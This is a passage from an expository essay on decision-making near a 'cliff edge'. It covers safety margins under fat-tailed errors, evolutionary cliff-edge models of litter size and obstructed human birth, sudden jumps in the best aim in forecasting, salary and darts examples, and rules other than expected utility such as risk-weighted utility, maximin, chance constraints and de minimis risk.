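When a disaster is worth −100, fat tails triple the chance of disaster but narrow the best margin slightly. The best margin depends mainly on how many outcomes lie right at the edge, because a small retreat would save only those. At a distance of about 2.7, the two curves are almost equally high. The fat-tailed curve has far more probability further out, but a small retreat would not save those outcomes.

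With a disaster of −1,000, the margin widens by 2.2 units instead of 0.7. Far from the aim, the density of this fat-tailed curve falls as the fourth power of the distance, so each tenfold increase in the drop multiplies the margin by roughly 1.8. At −1,000 the attempt is worth only slightly more than calling it off, and at −10,000 the agent should not try.

Assuming normal errors is therefore most dangerous when the disaster is very bad. If the disaster had a utility of −1,000, an agent that wrongly made this assumption would aim at 6.54 and expect to cross the edge about once in 3,800 attempts. It would actually cross about once in 216. Its true expected utility would be 1.8, so it would have done better to call off the attempt, even though aiming at 5.06 would have made the attempt worthwhile.

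Fat tails can also arise when the agent is unsure of its own accuracy. Vasermanis and colleagues warn that firms usually estimate the parameters of their process and then treat the estimates as the true values, which can lead to serious errors when data are scarce. If an agent's errors are normal but it has estimated σ from only a few trials, the standard statistical approach is to use a Student-t distribution for its next attempt.

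### Litters, broods and births

Biologists made the same calculation independently. In many birds and mammals, the most common number of young is smaller than the number that would leave the most survivors. In 1968 Mountford proposed an explanation based on guinea pigs. A female's genes do not fix her litter size exactly, so her litters vary around an average. If survival falls steeply in litters just above the most productive size, and only gently below it, the females that leave the most descendants are those whose average is somewhat below that size.

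The average that the genes produce corresponds to the aim, although nobody chooses it. The variation around that average corresponds to execution error, and the number of surviving descendants corresponds to utility. Natural selection favours the average with the highest expected number of descendants. Biologists call this the *cliff-edge* effect.

Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, turned this into a general model and tested it on three traits. One was the dark wing patch of male damselflies, which attracts females but makes the males easier for birds to catch. Fitness peaked at a patch length of 17.52 mm and fell more steeply above that length than below it. The average that best fitted the wild population was 16.93 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm.

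Vercken and colleagues re-analysed Mountford's guinea pig data and got a different result from his. Fitness was highest for litters of two to three, but it fell more steeply below that range than above it, and the best-fitting average was 3.05, just above the range. The predicted spread of litter sizes differed from the observed one by less than 3.5 percent. This match is limited evidence for their model because they had no data on how litter size affects the mother's own survival. They assumed a straight-line relationship and chose its slope, and the amount of variation, to fit. They also list other possible explanations for small broods, such as large broods reducing the parents' survival and later breeding.

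The most developed application is to human birth. In *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (2016), Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues ask why obstructed labour is so common, occurring in 3 to 6 percent of births worldwide, even though it often kills mother and child without surgery. They define D as the newborn's size minus the size of the mother's pelvic canal. In their model, fitness rises steadily until D reaches zero, because larger newborns survive better and a narrower pelvis supports the internal organs better. When D is above zero, the baby does not fit and fitness drops to zero.

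If fitness at the edge is 1 and each standard deviation of D adds 0.1, the margin condition becomes φ(k)/Φ(k) = 0.1, so k = 1.7 and 4.5 percent of births fall beyond the edge. That share is much higher than in the standard example because the drop is small relative to the slope. Falling over the edge loses as much fitness as retreating ten standard deviations, compared with 110 in the standard example with σ = 1.

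Mitteroecker and colleagues also consider men, who inherit many of the same genes but have no such edge. If the same genes set these dimensions in both sexes, the best average moves to 1.2 standard deviations from the edge, and 11.1 percent of women are affected.

Medical studies support the shape of the curve, since complications in them are only weakly related to head size over the normal range but rise sharply beyond the 90th to 95th percentile. The researchers inferred the slope from the rate of obstruction rather than measuring it, and found that rates of 2 to 6 percent would need only modest selection by the standards of other animals. They therefore showed that weak selection could keep the rate this high, but not that it does.

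The main objection is that today's rate of obstruction may not be an evolved balance. Grunstra (2026), in *Humans are not unique*, notes that obesity, diets rich in carbohydrates and stunted growth in the mother's childhood all make obstruction more likely, and that the way hospitals manage labour can add complications. Some births may therefore fall beyond the edge because living conditions changed faster than bodies could evolve. *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, a 2023 defence of the view that opposing pressures shaped the pelvis, accepts that very large fetuses may have been rare before farming. The objection does not undermine the argument that the best average lies short of the peak, but it makes the present rate of obstruction poor evidence for that argument.

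Caesarean sections offer a rough test, because they remove the drop. Mitteroecker and colleagues predicted that about two generations of routine surgery would have raised the share of babies too large for the mother's pelvis by 9 to 20 percent, for example from 3 percent of births to 3.6 percent. In *Are human heads getting larger?*, the obstetrician Grossman objected that they cited no evidence that newborns' heads had grown.

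Watson, Frémondière and colleagues (2026), in *Over the edge*, have since compared Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013, using a combined measure of fit. The proportion of births at risk rose from 0.05 to 14.6 percent. They take this as support for the model. The change is in the direction the model predicts, but it is a nearly 300-fold rise, and the model allows for a rise of only about a fifth. Relaxed selection can hardly explain more than a small part of it, and differences in nutrition or between the two populations seem much more likely causes. The early figure is also a problem for the model, which was meant to explain why several percent of births were obstructed before surgery was safe. However, the study's threshold for risk may not coincide with the true edge.

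Evidence from other species is more favorable to the model. Grunstra finds that difficult births occur across a wide range of placental mammals, including wild ones without hospitals or modern diets, and that babies too large for the birth canal are especially common in species with big, well-developed newborns. Japanese macaques are one exception. Their newborns also fit tightly in the pelvis, but in one semi-free-ranging population of 112 females, no mother died in childbirth in 27 years.

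## Why the best aim can jump when accuracy or values change slightly

In the standard example, the agent's best aim moves smoothly away from the edge as σ grows, until the agent does better to call off the attempt. This movement is smooth because the expected utility of an attempt has a single peak, which shifts only a little when σ changes a little. In other problems, expected utility has two peaks that are far apart. A slight change in accuracy or values can then change which peak is higher, so the best aim jumps from one to the other.

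Suppose a team can land a probe at either of two sites and gets nothing if it misses both. The first site is 2 units wide, and landing there is worth 10. The second is 6 units wide, and landing there is worth 6. Their centres are 20 units apart. Errors follow a bell curve, so the team should aim at the centre of one site or the other.

| σ | Expected utility, narrow site | Expected utility, wide site |
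| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.54 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 6.83 | 5.98 |
| 1.2 | 5.95 | 5.93 |
| 1.22 | 5.88 | 5.92 |
| 1.5 | 4.95 | 5.73 |

At σ = 1.2 the team should aim at the narrow site, and at σ = 1.22 it should aim at the wide one. The two sites are equally good at a value of σ near 1.21. This value is a *tie point*, where two distant aims have equal expected utility and the best aim jumps from one to the other. A small change in how much a landing is worth has the same effect. If σ stays at 1.2 but a landing at the narrow site is worth 9.9 instead of 10, the wide site becomes the better choice.

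Although the aim moves by 20 units, the team's expected utility falls only from 5.95 to 5.92. Berge's maximum theorem explains why. Suppose expected utility varies continuously with both the aim and some parameter, such as σ, and the agent chooses from a fixed, bounded range of aims that includes its endpoints. Then the highest achievable expected utility also varies continuously with the parameter. The best aim can jump, but only at a parameter value where the old and new aims are equally good, so it never jumps if there is only one best aim at every parameter value.

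### Forecasting near the mean or near the mode

The forecasting game that Bonanno and Zeeman describe, with its prize for being nearly right and its fine for being badly wrong, produces a jump of this kind. Everyone has the same information, but some agents care more about the prize and others more about the fine. If α is the weight an agent puts on the prize, it should choose the forecast x that maximises

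α · B(x) + (1 − α) · F(x)

where B(x) is the chance of winning the prize and F(x) is the chance of avoiding the fine.

These two aims conflict when a long tail of high values skews the quantity's distribution. To win the prize, an agent should forecast close to the mode, the most likely value. To avoid the fine, it should forecast nearer the mean, which the long tail pulls upwards. As α rises, the best forecast can jump from the mean towards the mode instead of moving gradually.

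In Bonanno and Zeeman's worked case, the quantity being forecast lies between 0 and 6, with a mode of 0.5 and a mean of about 1.6. A forecast wins the prize if it is within 0.1 of the true value and incurs the fine if it is off by more than 2. Two forecasts tie at α = 0.52, where the best forecast drops from about 2.03 to 0.53. The lower forecast has an 18 percent chance of the prize and a 24 percent chance of the fine, compared with 3 percent and 8 percent for the higher one.

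Bonanno and Zeeman call it *divergence* when agents on either side of the tie point have nearly the same characteristics and aims but make very different choices. They call the gap between those choices *inaccessibility*. No agent in this case should forecast 1 or 1.5, whatever its α.

A lopsided distribution doesn't guarantee a jump. In the worked case, the best aim jumps only if the mean exceeds the mode by more than about 0.5. The lognormal and the Pareto can produce jumps in this game, but some lopsided distributions, such as the gamma, never do.

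The penalty for error also has to level off. If the loss were the square of the error, the best forecast would always be the mean, which moves smoothly as the agent's beliefs change. For this reason, Smith (1977) used losses with an upper limit to try to build forecasting models that can "change their minds" in a doctoral thesis, *Problems in Bayesian Statistics Relating to Discontinuous Phenomena, Catastrophe Theory, and Forecasting*. Bonanno and Zeeman took their forecasting game from Smith, Harrison and Zeeman (1981).

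### A pessimist who asks for more

Bonanno and Zeeman's second example produces a stranger jump. A firm has a secret maximum salary, S, between 0 and 1. Each worker names a salary, gets the job at that salary if it is below S, and otherwise gets nothing. A worker's utility equals the salary received.

Workers differ in their beliefs about S. Each worker's probability density for S has two levels, a high level b over low salaries and a low level c over the rest. These beliefs imply that a low request x succeeds with probability 1 − bx, and a high one with probability c(1 − x). Multiplying each by x gives expected utility, which has two peaks:

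- a low request of 1/(2b), worth 1/(4b)
- a high request of 1/2, worth c/4

The peaks are equally high when c = 1/b. Suppose c = 1/3, so the tie point is at b = 3.

| b | Best low request | Its expected utility | Expected utility of asking for 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2.9 | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.083 |
| 3.1 | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.083 |

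A higher b means more pessimism, because it lowers the chance of success for some requests and doesn't raise it for any. As b rises towards 3, the best request falls towards 1/6. Just past 3, the best request jumps to 1/2, so a slightly more pessimistic worker asks for three times as much.

Raising b moves probability from middling values of S to low ones without changing the probability of high ones. A modest request therefore becomes less attractive, while the chance of getting 1/2 stays at one in six. Once the modest request is worth less than asking for 1/2, the worker switches and gambles on the firm being generous.

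Pessimism can also lower the request, as expected. If b stays at 3 and c falls past 1/3, high salaries become less likely, and the request drops from 1/2 to 1/6. Both changes cross the same tie point, so knowing that a worker is near it isn't enough to tell whether slightly more pessimism would raise or lower the request.

Bonanno and Zeeman note that similar results hold for risk-averse workers. For example, if utility is the square root of salary and c is still 1/3, the tie point moves to b = 9. A risk-averse worker keeps to the cautious request for longer, but the jump is then from 1/27 to 1/3, a ninefold increase.

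### Which kinds of jump are possible

Bonanno and Zeeman show that such jumps do not depend on the particular formulas in these two examples. They use *catastrophe theory*, the branch of mathematics that classifies how a smooth change in conditions can suddenly change a system's behaviour. They consider agents who differ in one characteristic, such as α, in an environment that varies in one respect, such as how lopsided the distribution is. Each agent maximises a function that changes smoothly with both the characteristic and the environment.

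Only four patterns are then possible around any combination of agent and environment, apart from exceptional cases that an arbitrarily small adjustment would remove. The best choice may vary smoothly, or it may jump across a line of tie points. A line of tie points may also begin at that combination, so that the best choice varies smoothly on one side and jumps by a growing amount on the other. Finally, three distant choices may tie where three lines of tie points meet. Small changes to the model can shift these patterns but not remove them. The theorem does not show how often jumps occur in real decisions.

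Bonanno and Zeeman point out that if data show people clustering around two distant choices with few in between, the gap may be real, and a researcher who treats it as noise and fits a smooth curve will miss it. They suggest fitting a model that allows a jump and testing it against the data.

### Darts

The dartboard is a familiar case with two dimensions and many peaks. It has 20 numbered sectors, with a narrow ring halfway out that triples a sector's number and another at the rim that doubles it. The highest score is 60, for the treble 20 at the top. But the 20 sits between the 1 and the 5, so a slight miss to either side scores far less. The 19, near the bottom, sits between the 3 and the 7.

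*A Statistician Plays Darts* (Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, 2011) traces the best aim for players of different accuracy. Its simplest model assumes that errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, in every direction. *Analysing the standard dartboard*, a blog post that repeats the calculation, puts the best aim at the treble 20 when σ is below about 17 mm. At that value, the best aim jumps to the treble 19, about 20 cm away, and as σ grows further it drifts towards the bullseye. The expected score at the jump is about 20 points.

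The Register reported in 2007 that Matthew Aitkenhead, a soil scientist, had already found this jump. He measured real scatter by throwing darts at paper pinned to a board, and found that as accuracy declined, the best aim moved slightly above the treble 20, then jumped a long way towards the treble 19.

The best aim also jumps under a very different assumption about the errors. Franzén, Steif and Wästlund (2020), in *Where to stand when playing darts?*, assume the dart is equally likely to land anywhere within a disc around the aim. As the disc's radius increases, the best aim jumps from the 20 sector to the 19 sector at 39 mm, and again to a point near the treble 7 at 43 mm. A disc of radius 39 mm has a standard deviation of 19.5 mm in each direction, not far from the 17 mm of the bell curve.

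At the other extreme, Toohie, McGuire and Pohl (2013), in *One Hundred and Eighty!*, simulated errors with very fat tails and again found a distinct jump in the best aim between the treble 20 and the lower left of the board. They suggest that the best aim stays at one peak, surrounded by lower scores, until another peak becomes higher.

The shape of the scatter affects where the jumps occur. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024) compared three shapes in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*.

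| Scatter | Smaller σ at the jump | Where the best aim goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal in all directions | 16 mm | Treble 20 to treble 19 |
| Twice as wide horizontally | 9 mm | Treble 20 to treble 19 |
| Twice as wide vertically | 18 mm | Treble 20 to treble 19 |
| Twice as wide vertically | 23 mm | 19 sector to 11 sector |

Horizontal errors carry a dart aimed at the treble 20 into the 1 or the 5, while vertical errors often leave it in the 20 sector. A player whose darts scatter mainly up and down can therefore keep aiming at the 20 for longer as accuracy gets worse. Füllgraf and Gemmer think ordinary players' darts usually scatter this way because of the throwing motion.

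If a player's scatter is equal in all directions, the best aim jumps when only half of their darts land within slightly under 2 cm of the point they aim at. Choosing the best aim gains up to 7.5 points per three darts over always aiming at the treble 20. When the scatter's standard deviation, σ, is about 6 cm or more, choosing the best aim gains almost nothing over aiming at the bullseye.

These results use points as utility, which is reasonable only early in a game. In the usual form of darts, a player must finish on exactly zero with a double, so the best aim depends on the player's remaining score. It also depends on the opponent's remaining score. Haugh and Wang (2022), in *Play Like the Pros?*, estimate that taking the opponent's score into account raises a top professional's chance of winning a single game by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

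### What a hit reveals about the thrower

According to the forum comment that supplied the satellite example, if a darts player's errors are spread evenly over a disc, the best aim jumps from region to region as accuracy changes. The calculation by Franzén and colleagues uses this model and confirms the claim.

The comment also placed the best aim for a moderately accurate player between the treble 16 and the bullseye. With equal horizontal and vertical scatter, this is right only for players much less accurate than those at the jump. As accuracy falls, the best aim reaches the treble 19 first, then crosses the 16 on its way to the bullseye. With mainly vertical scatter, it moves through the 11 and the 8 instead.

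Whether "moderate" players are that inaccurate depends on who counts as moderate. In Makhamra, Satynska and Weselcouch (2025), in *Darts Analysis*, most of the 45 amateurs in a college tournament averaged 11 to 13 points per throw. A player with σ = 25 mm could average 15.8 by aiming well, so these amateurs either scattered their darts more widely than that or aimed badly. A dart thrown at random at the board scores about 12, according to Science Focus' *Where on the dartboard should useless players aim?*

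The third claim is that where a dart lands is evidence of how skilled the player thinks they are. Suppose all players know their own accuracy and want the most points from one throw. According to the comment, a player who hits the treble 1 probably has a higher opinion of their own skill than one who hits the treble 14, and a player who hits the bullseye probably has the lowest opinion of the three. These hits score 3, 42 and 50 points, so ranking the players by score gives the reverse order.

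The claim about the treble 1 is well supported, because the treble 1 lies beside the treble 20, where only accurate players should aim. If throws scatter in a bell curve, equally in every direction, an accurate player (σ = 15 mm) who aims at the treble 20 hits the treble 1 about 3 percent of the time, while a wild player (σ = 80 mm) who aims at the centre hits it about 0.3 percent of the time. Professional records are consistent with this. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (Haugh and Wang, 2024) examines 117,600 professional throws at the treble 20, of which 41.2 percent hit it. It counts only the 20, 5 and 1 sectors as possible results, because professionals so rarely miss by more.

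Ranking the treble 14 above the bullseye is more doubtful. Suppose two players both aim at the centre, one with σ = 50 mm and the other with σ = 80 mm. The more accurate player hits the bullseye more often (0.8 percent of throws against 0.3 percent), but the less accurate player hits the treble 14 more often (0.28 percent against 0.20 percent). A treble 14 is therefore evidence that the player who threw it is the less accurate of the two.

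The comment's ranking could still be right if many middling players aim close to the 14. If their darts scatter equally in every direction, these players should aim lower, around the 7 and the 16. But if the scatter is mainly vertical, players just past the second jump should aim at the 11, directly below the 14, and would often hit the 14 by mistake. So the ranking depends on how darts scatter, and the comment assumed that they scatter equally in every direction.

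### When greater accuracy makes things worse

A more accurate player can have a lower expected score than a less accurate one, even when both choose their best aim. Franzén and colleagues show this with a striped target, whose stripes are 1 unit wide and alternately worth 1 and 0. One player's darts land with equal probability anywhere in an interval 2 units long. Wherever this player aims, half the interval lies on winning stripes, so the expected score is 1/2. A second, less accurate player's darts spread evenly over an interval 3 units long. By lining it up with two winning stripes and the losing one between them, this player gets an expected score of 2/3.

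The same thing happens on a real dartboard if errors are spread evenly over a disc. As the radius grows from 33.6 to 35.7 mm, the best expected score rises from 18.45 to 18.60 points, because the larger disc can cover most of both the treble 20 and the double 20. Franzén and colleagues found at least seven such rises. The clearest occurs just before the radius reaches 107 mm, when the disc becomes big enough to cover the entire treble ring.

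A simpler case combines this effect with a jump in the best aim. Suppose an outcome y is worth cos(y), and the error is either +d or −d with equal probability. The expected utility of aiming at a is then cos(a) · cos(d). The best aim is 0 when d is less than π/2. Once d passes π/2, cos(d) becomes negative and the best aim jumps to π. At d = π/2 every aim is worth 0, but by d = π the best aim is worth 1, as much as with no error.

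Franzén and colleagues also give a condition under which the accurate player can never do worse, namely that they can imitate the inaccurate player by adding random noise to their aim. For example, bell-curve errors with σ = 1, plus independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of √3, have exactly the same distribution as errors with σ = 2. The expected score from a randomly shifted aim is an average of the expected scores from fixed aims, so at least one fixed aim does as well or better.

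Error distributions that allow this at every scale, such as the normal and the fat-tailed Student-t, are called *self-decomposable*. But if errors have a maximum size, greater accuracy hurts for some pattern of payoffs. This applies to discs, intervals and the three fixed sizes of error used earlier.

Some payoff patterns also rule out the problem, whatever the errors are like. Franzén and colleagues prove that greater accuracy never hurts if payoffs never rise as outcomes move away from a single peak in any direction. The standard example meets this condition, with its peak at 10. An agent that halves its errors can also halve its margin, which puts every outcome half as far from 10 as before. Outcomes on the safe side improve, and none crosses to the wrong side of the edge.

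All this assumes that the agent chooses the best aim for its accuracy. If it mistakenly aims at 10.5 in the standard example, greater accuracy lowers its expected utility, from about −66 with σ = 1 to almost −100 with σ = 0.1. This is because the larger errors with σ = 1 often bring it back to safety.

### Whether a jump is a defect

Smith proposed as a test that close prior beliefs should lead to close decisions. Otherwise an agent would have to know its own probabilities exactly for the calculation to be meaningful, and nobody does. Jumps appear to fail this test. In the salary example, a worker who cannot tell whether b is 2.9 or 3.1 doesn't know whether to ask for 0.17 or 0.5.

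However, the worker doesn't need to know b exactly. If b is really 3.1 and the worker, believing it to be 2.9, asks for 0.172, the expected utility is 0.080 instead of 0.083. Near a tie point, small errors in belief can change the choice a lot but lower expected utility only slightly. For an agent that cares about results, stable expected utility seems more important than a stable choice.

A rule that never jumped would do worse. To move its aim continuously from the narrow landing site to the wide one as σ grows, the team would have to aim at the worthless ground between them for some values of σ. If one engineer estimates σ at 1.2 and another at 1.22, they will recommend different sites, and aiming at either one is far better than compromising on a point between them.

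Jumps cause practical trouble when changing course itself reduces utility. Suppose switching sites reduces the team's utility by 0.1. The team should then stay with the narrow site until σ passes about 1.24 and, once it has switched, return only if σ falls below about 1.18. Between these values, the best choice depends on which site the team was already preparing for. Without a penalty for switching, a team whose estimate of σ wavered around 1.21 might keep changing its plans for almost no gain.

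The tie depends on judging aims by expected utility alone. At σ = 1.21, the narrow site offers a 59 percent chance of 10, and the wide one a 99 percent chance of 6. A team that also wanted to avoid ending up with nothing would switch to the wide site at a smaller σ.

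## Rules other than expected utility, compared on one example

A team needs a rule other than expected utility if its aversion to ending up with nothing is stronger than its utilities reflect. The main alternatives are easiest to compare when errors have a maximum size, so suppose that in the standard example the error is equally likely to be anything from −w to w.

Each rule in the first comparison then puts the aim at 10 − w, where the largest overshoot lands on the edge and is still safe. Aiming lower would make every outcome worse. Aiming higher by a small distance h would gain at most h, but it would add a chance of h/(2w) of falling over the edge, a drop of 110. The expected loss exceeds the gain as long as w is below 55. An agent that gives bad outcomes extra weight has at least as much reason not to aim higher.

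The rules disagree about when to call off. If the aim is 10 − w, the outcomes are spread evenly between 10 − 2w and 10. Each rule reduces that spread to one figure, and the agent compares it with 3. Expected utility uses the average, 10 − w. *Maximin* uses the worst possible outcome, 10 − 2w. A *tail average* is the mean of a fixed share of the outcomes at the worst end, such as the worst tenth. Here the worst tenth runs from 10 − 2w to 10 − 1.8w, so its mean is 10 − 1.9w.

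Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends a rule called *risk-weighted expected utility*. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

The utilities are ordered from worst to best, starting with u₁, and P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

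If one try reaches a given level with probability p, two independent tries both reach it with probability p². An agent with this function therefore assigns an attempt a value equal to the average of the worse of two tries. When outcomes are spread evenly over a range, that average is a third of the way up the range, at 10 − 2w + 2w/3.

| Rule | Value of aiming at 10 − w | Value when w = 4 | Calls off above |
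| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 10 − w | 6 | w = 7 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 10 − 4w/3 | 4.67 | w = 5.25 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 10 − 1.9w | 2.4 | w ≈ 3.68 |
| Maximin | 10 − 2w | 2 | w = 3.5 |

All four are the same rule with different weights. The rule becomes maximin if r(p) is 0 for every p below 1, and it becomes the tail average if r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.9 and then rises linearly to 1.

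### Minimax regret

An agent can also judge an option by how much better another option might have done. An option's *regret* in a given state of the world (here, a given error) is the best utility any available option would have given in that state, minus the utility this option gives. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Like maximin, it needs no probabilities. People also seem to anticipate regret when they choose.

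In the standard example, the rule agrees with maximin. For any error e, aiming at 10 − e would have produced exactly 10, so regret is always 10 minus the actual utility and is largest when the outcome is worst. The maximum regret is 2w for aiming at 10 − w and 7 for calling off, so the agent calls off once w exceeds 3.5.

This agreement depends on the list of aims. Suppose the agent can only aim at 10 − w or call off the attempt. Attempting now risks a regret of at most 3 − (10 − 2w) = 2w − 7, and calling off still risks a regret of 7, so the agent makes the attempt as long as w is below 7. Removing aims it would never have chosen doubles the error it will accept.

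*Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making* (Savochkin, 2014) illustrates an apparent problem with Savage's classic model of regret, using a Powerball draw for almost $600 million. Under the model, anyone who hears the winning numbers should feel terrible, because they could have picked them. The aim that would have exactly cancelled the error is the same kind of missed opportunity. A defender of the model could exclude such aims, but would then need another rule for deciding which aims to include.

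### Errors with no maximum size

When errors follow a bell curve, every aim carries some risk of disaster, so the worst case of any attempt is −100 or lower. An agent using maximin therefore always calls off the attempt, even if it has σ = 0.01 and could aim at 9.95, where it would cross the edge about three times in ten million attempts. An agent using minimax regret also calls off the attempt, because going ahead risks a regret of at least 110.

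The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents maximin as a rule for complete ignorance, where it is most plausible, but an agent that knows its own σ is not completely ignorant. The Hurwicz criterion, which takes a fixed weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, does no better when the size of errors is unlimited. With equal weights, an attempt scores at most (10 − 100)/2 = −45.

If real errors have a limit, as a defender of maximin may argue, the rule's choice depends entirely on where that limit is. With σ = 1, a maximin agent that considers errors above 3.4 impossible makes the attempt, and one that puts the limit at 3.6 stays at home. Hardly any evidence would let the agent determine which limit is right.

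Risk-weighted utility and the tail average still give a best aim when errors can be arbitrarily large. With σ = 1 and r(p) = p², risk-weighted utility puts the best aim at about 7.02, slightly further back than the 7.25 given by expected utility. The difference is small because squaring p weights a disaster by the chance of at least one in two independent tries. That is almost double the chance for one try, and doubling the weight of a disaster widens the margin only a little. Averaging the worst tenth of outcomes gives a best aim of about 6.52.

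The tail average is the harder of the two to defend. With evenly spread errors and w = 3.7, an attempt has an average value of 6.3 and beats calling off about 19 times in 20, but the agent turns it down because its worst tenth averages 2.97. No change to the other nine tenths could make the agent accept. An agent can soften the rule by averaging a larger share of outcomes. For example, the worst half averages 10 − 1.5w, which raises the switching point to w = 4.67.

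### Buchak's case for weighting risk

Buchak's main argument is that expected utility leaves out part of what it takes to pursue one's ends well. Utilities measure how much the agent values each end, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to bring it about. According to Buchak, the agent must also judge how far to accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Two people who agree on every utility and probability might still choose differently, one preferring a good chance of a moderate result and the other a small chance of an excellent one.

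Maurice Allais's example supports this. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities gives both preferences under expected utility, because both choices involve the same trade: giving up a 1 percent chance of $1 million to turn a 10 percent chance of $1 million into a 10 percent chance of $5 million. With r(p) = p², the step from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.0021 of weight, while the step from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.0199.

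According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most widely discussed worry is inconsistency over time. Suppose an attempt has a 96 percent chance of 10 and a 4 percent chance of disaster. A coin toss first decides whether the team receives 10 or must choose between making the attempt and calling it off. Before the toss, with r(p) = p², planning to make the attempt scores 5.64 and planning to call it off scores 4.75. If the toss leaves the team with the choice, the attempt scores 1.38 and calling it off scores 3. The team then drops the plan it preferred, although it has learned nothing new about the attempt.

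The team could stick to its plan and make an attempt that now looks worse than stopping. Or it could foresee that it won't stick to the plan, choose accordingly, and settle for 4.75 when 5.64 was available. An agent that maximises expected utility never faces this choice, which seems an advantage wherever decisions come in stages.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. The usual method is to describe outcomes more finely, so that getting nothing after giving up a sure million is worse than merely getting nothing. In the standard example, an expected-utility agent that rates disaster at −200 instead of −100 aims at about 7.02, as the risk-weighted agent does. But the expected-utility agent calls off at σ = 2.32, and the risk-weighted agent at 1.92.

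Redescribing outcomes can make expected utility theory empty, because if any difference between two situations can count as a difference in outcome, no pattern of choices violates the theory. Buchak's theory at least represents the agent's attitude to risk with a single function, r, which the agent has to apply in the same way to every gamble.

### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* caps the probability of disaster, and the agent then chooses the best option within the cap. Planners use such caps in spaceflight. With σ = 1 and a cap of 1 in 1,000, the margin must be at least 3.09, so the aim is about 6.91. The agent gives up 0.12 of expected utility compared with aiming at 7.25. When σ is below about 0.37, the cap has no effect because the best aim already keeps the chance of disaster under 1 in 1,000.

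A cap is attractive because people may be able to agree on an acceptable chance of disaster when they cannot agree on how bad a disaster would be. But the cap then stays the same for mild and severe disasters. If passing the edge were worth only −20, the agent would still keep a margin of at least 3.09, giving up half a unit of expected utility.

A cap on the chance of disaster can also make free information harmful, another problem the Stanford Encyclopedia lists for rules that depart from expected utility. Suppose a successful launch is worth 9, calling it off is worth 3, and a free test gives bad news 1 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is 5 percent after bad news and zero after good news. Without the test, the overall chance is 0.05 percent, so a team with a cap of 0.1 percent may launch. With the test, the team must call off the launch after bad news, even though launching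 would still have an expected utility of 0.95 · 9 − 5 = 3.55, so its expected utility is higher if it skips the test.

One reply is to apply the cap to the whole plan, including the test. The team may then launch after bad news, because the plan's overall risk is still 0.05 percent. But it would launch with a known 5 percent chance of disaster, the sort of risk people introduce caps to prevent.

A cap is also unreliable if the probabilities used to apply it are wrong. Savochkin makes this point about a rule by Riella and Teper, which limits the probability of doing worse than a default option by more than some margin. If a team believes that σ is 1 when it is 2, its aim of 6.91 has a 6.1 percent chance of disaster instead of 0.1 percent.

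### Ignoring small risks

A threshold can also lead an agent to take more risk. A *de minimis* rule lets the agent ignore any outcome whose probability falls below the threshold. As Martin Smith describes it in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the agent deletes those outcomes, rescales the remaining probabilities, and then calculates expected utility as usual.

With σ = 1 and a threshold of 1 percent, the agent moves its aim closer to the edge until the chance of disaster is just under 1 percent. This puts its aim at about 7.67, compared with 7.25 under expected utility, and more than triples the chance of disaster. The agent calculates that the attempt is worth 7.65, but the true expected utility is 6.57. If the disaster were worth −1,000, the agent would still aim at 7.67, and the true expected utility would be −2.4.

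The argument for ignoring small risks comes from very different cases. In one of Smith's examples, a stranger demands a wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he doesn't get it. Even if the chance that he carries out the threat is only one in a billion, the expected loss is several deaths. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore hand over the wallet, but most people would think it reasonable to refuse.

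Defenders of the rule can therefore answer that 1 percent is far too high a threshold. With σ = 1, any threshold below about 1 in 1,000 leaves the best aim in the standard example at 7.25. This answer works only if the disaster is no more than moderately bad, because for any threshold, a disaster could be bad enough that ignoring it would be a serious mistake.

A more basic difficulty is that the answer depends on how the agent divides up the outcomes. Smith imagines a house with a 1 in 20,000 chance of blue asbestos in the wall and the same chance of brown asbestos. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, someone about to drill may ignore each kind but not asbestos in general. Similarly, if half the disasters in the standard example come from a faulty valve and half from faulty guidance, an agent that lists them separately can ignore a total chance of disaster of up to 2 percent and aim at 7.95.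 If it lists every exact outcome, each has probability zero, so it ignores them all and has nothing left to calculate with.

### Smith's normic theory

Smith proposes deciding which outcomes to ignore by how *abnormal* they would be, meaning how much special explanation they would need. This is the *normic* conception of risk. A death during a short drive to the shops would need a special explanation, such as brake failure, but a particular ticket winning a fair lottery would not, however many tickets there were. Smith uses this contrast to explain why a person might drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache but refuse to enter an innocent person in a lottery whose winner is killed, even if the lottery were less likely to cause that person's death than the drive was to cause a death.

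Each outcome has a grade of abnormality (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the grade of "A or B" is the lower of the grades of A and B. Splitting an outcome therefore cannot make every part of it ignorable, so the asbestos problem does not arise. The agent ignores outcomes above a chosen grade and uses ordinary probabilities for the rest. Smith also allows the agent to count every outcome and maximise expected utility.

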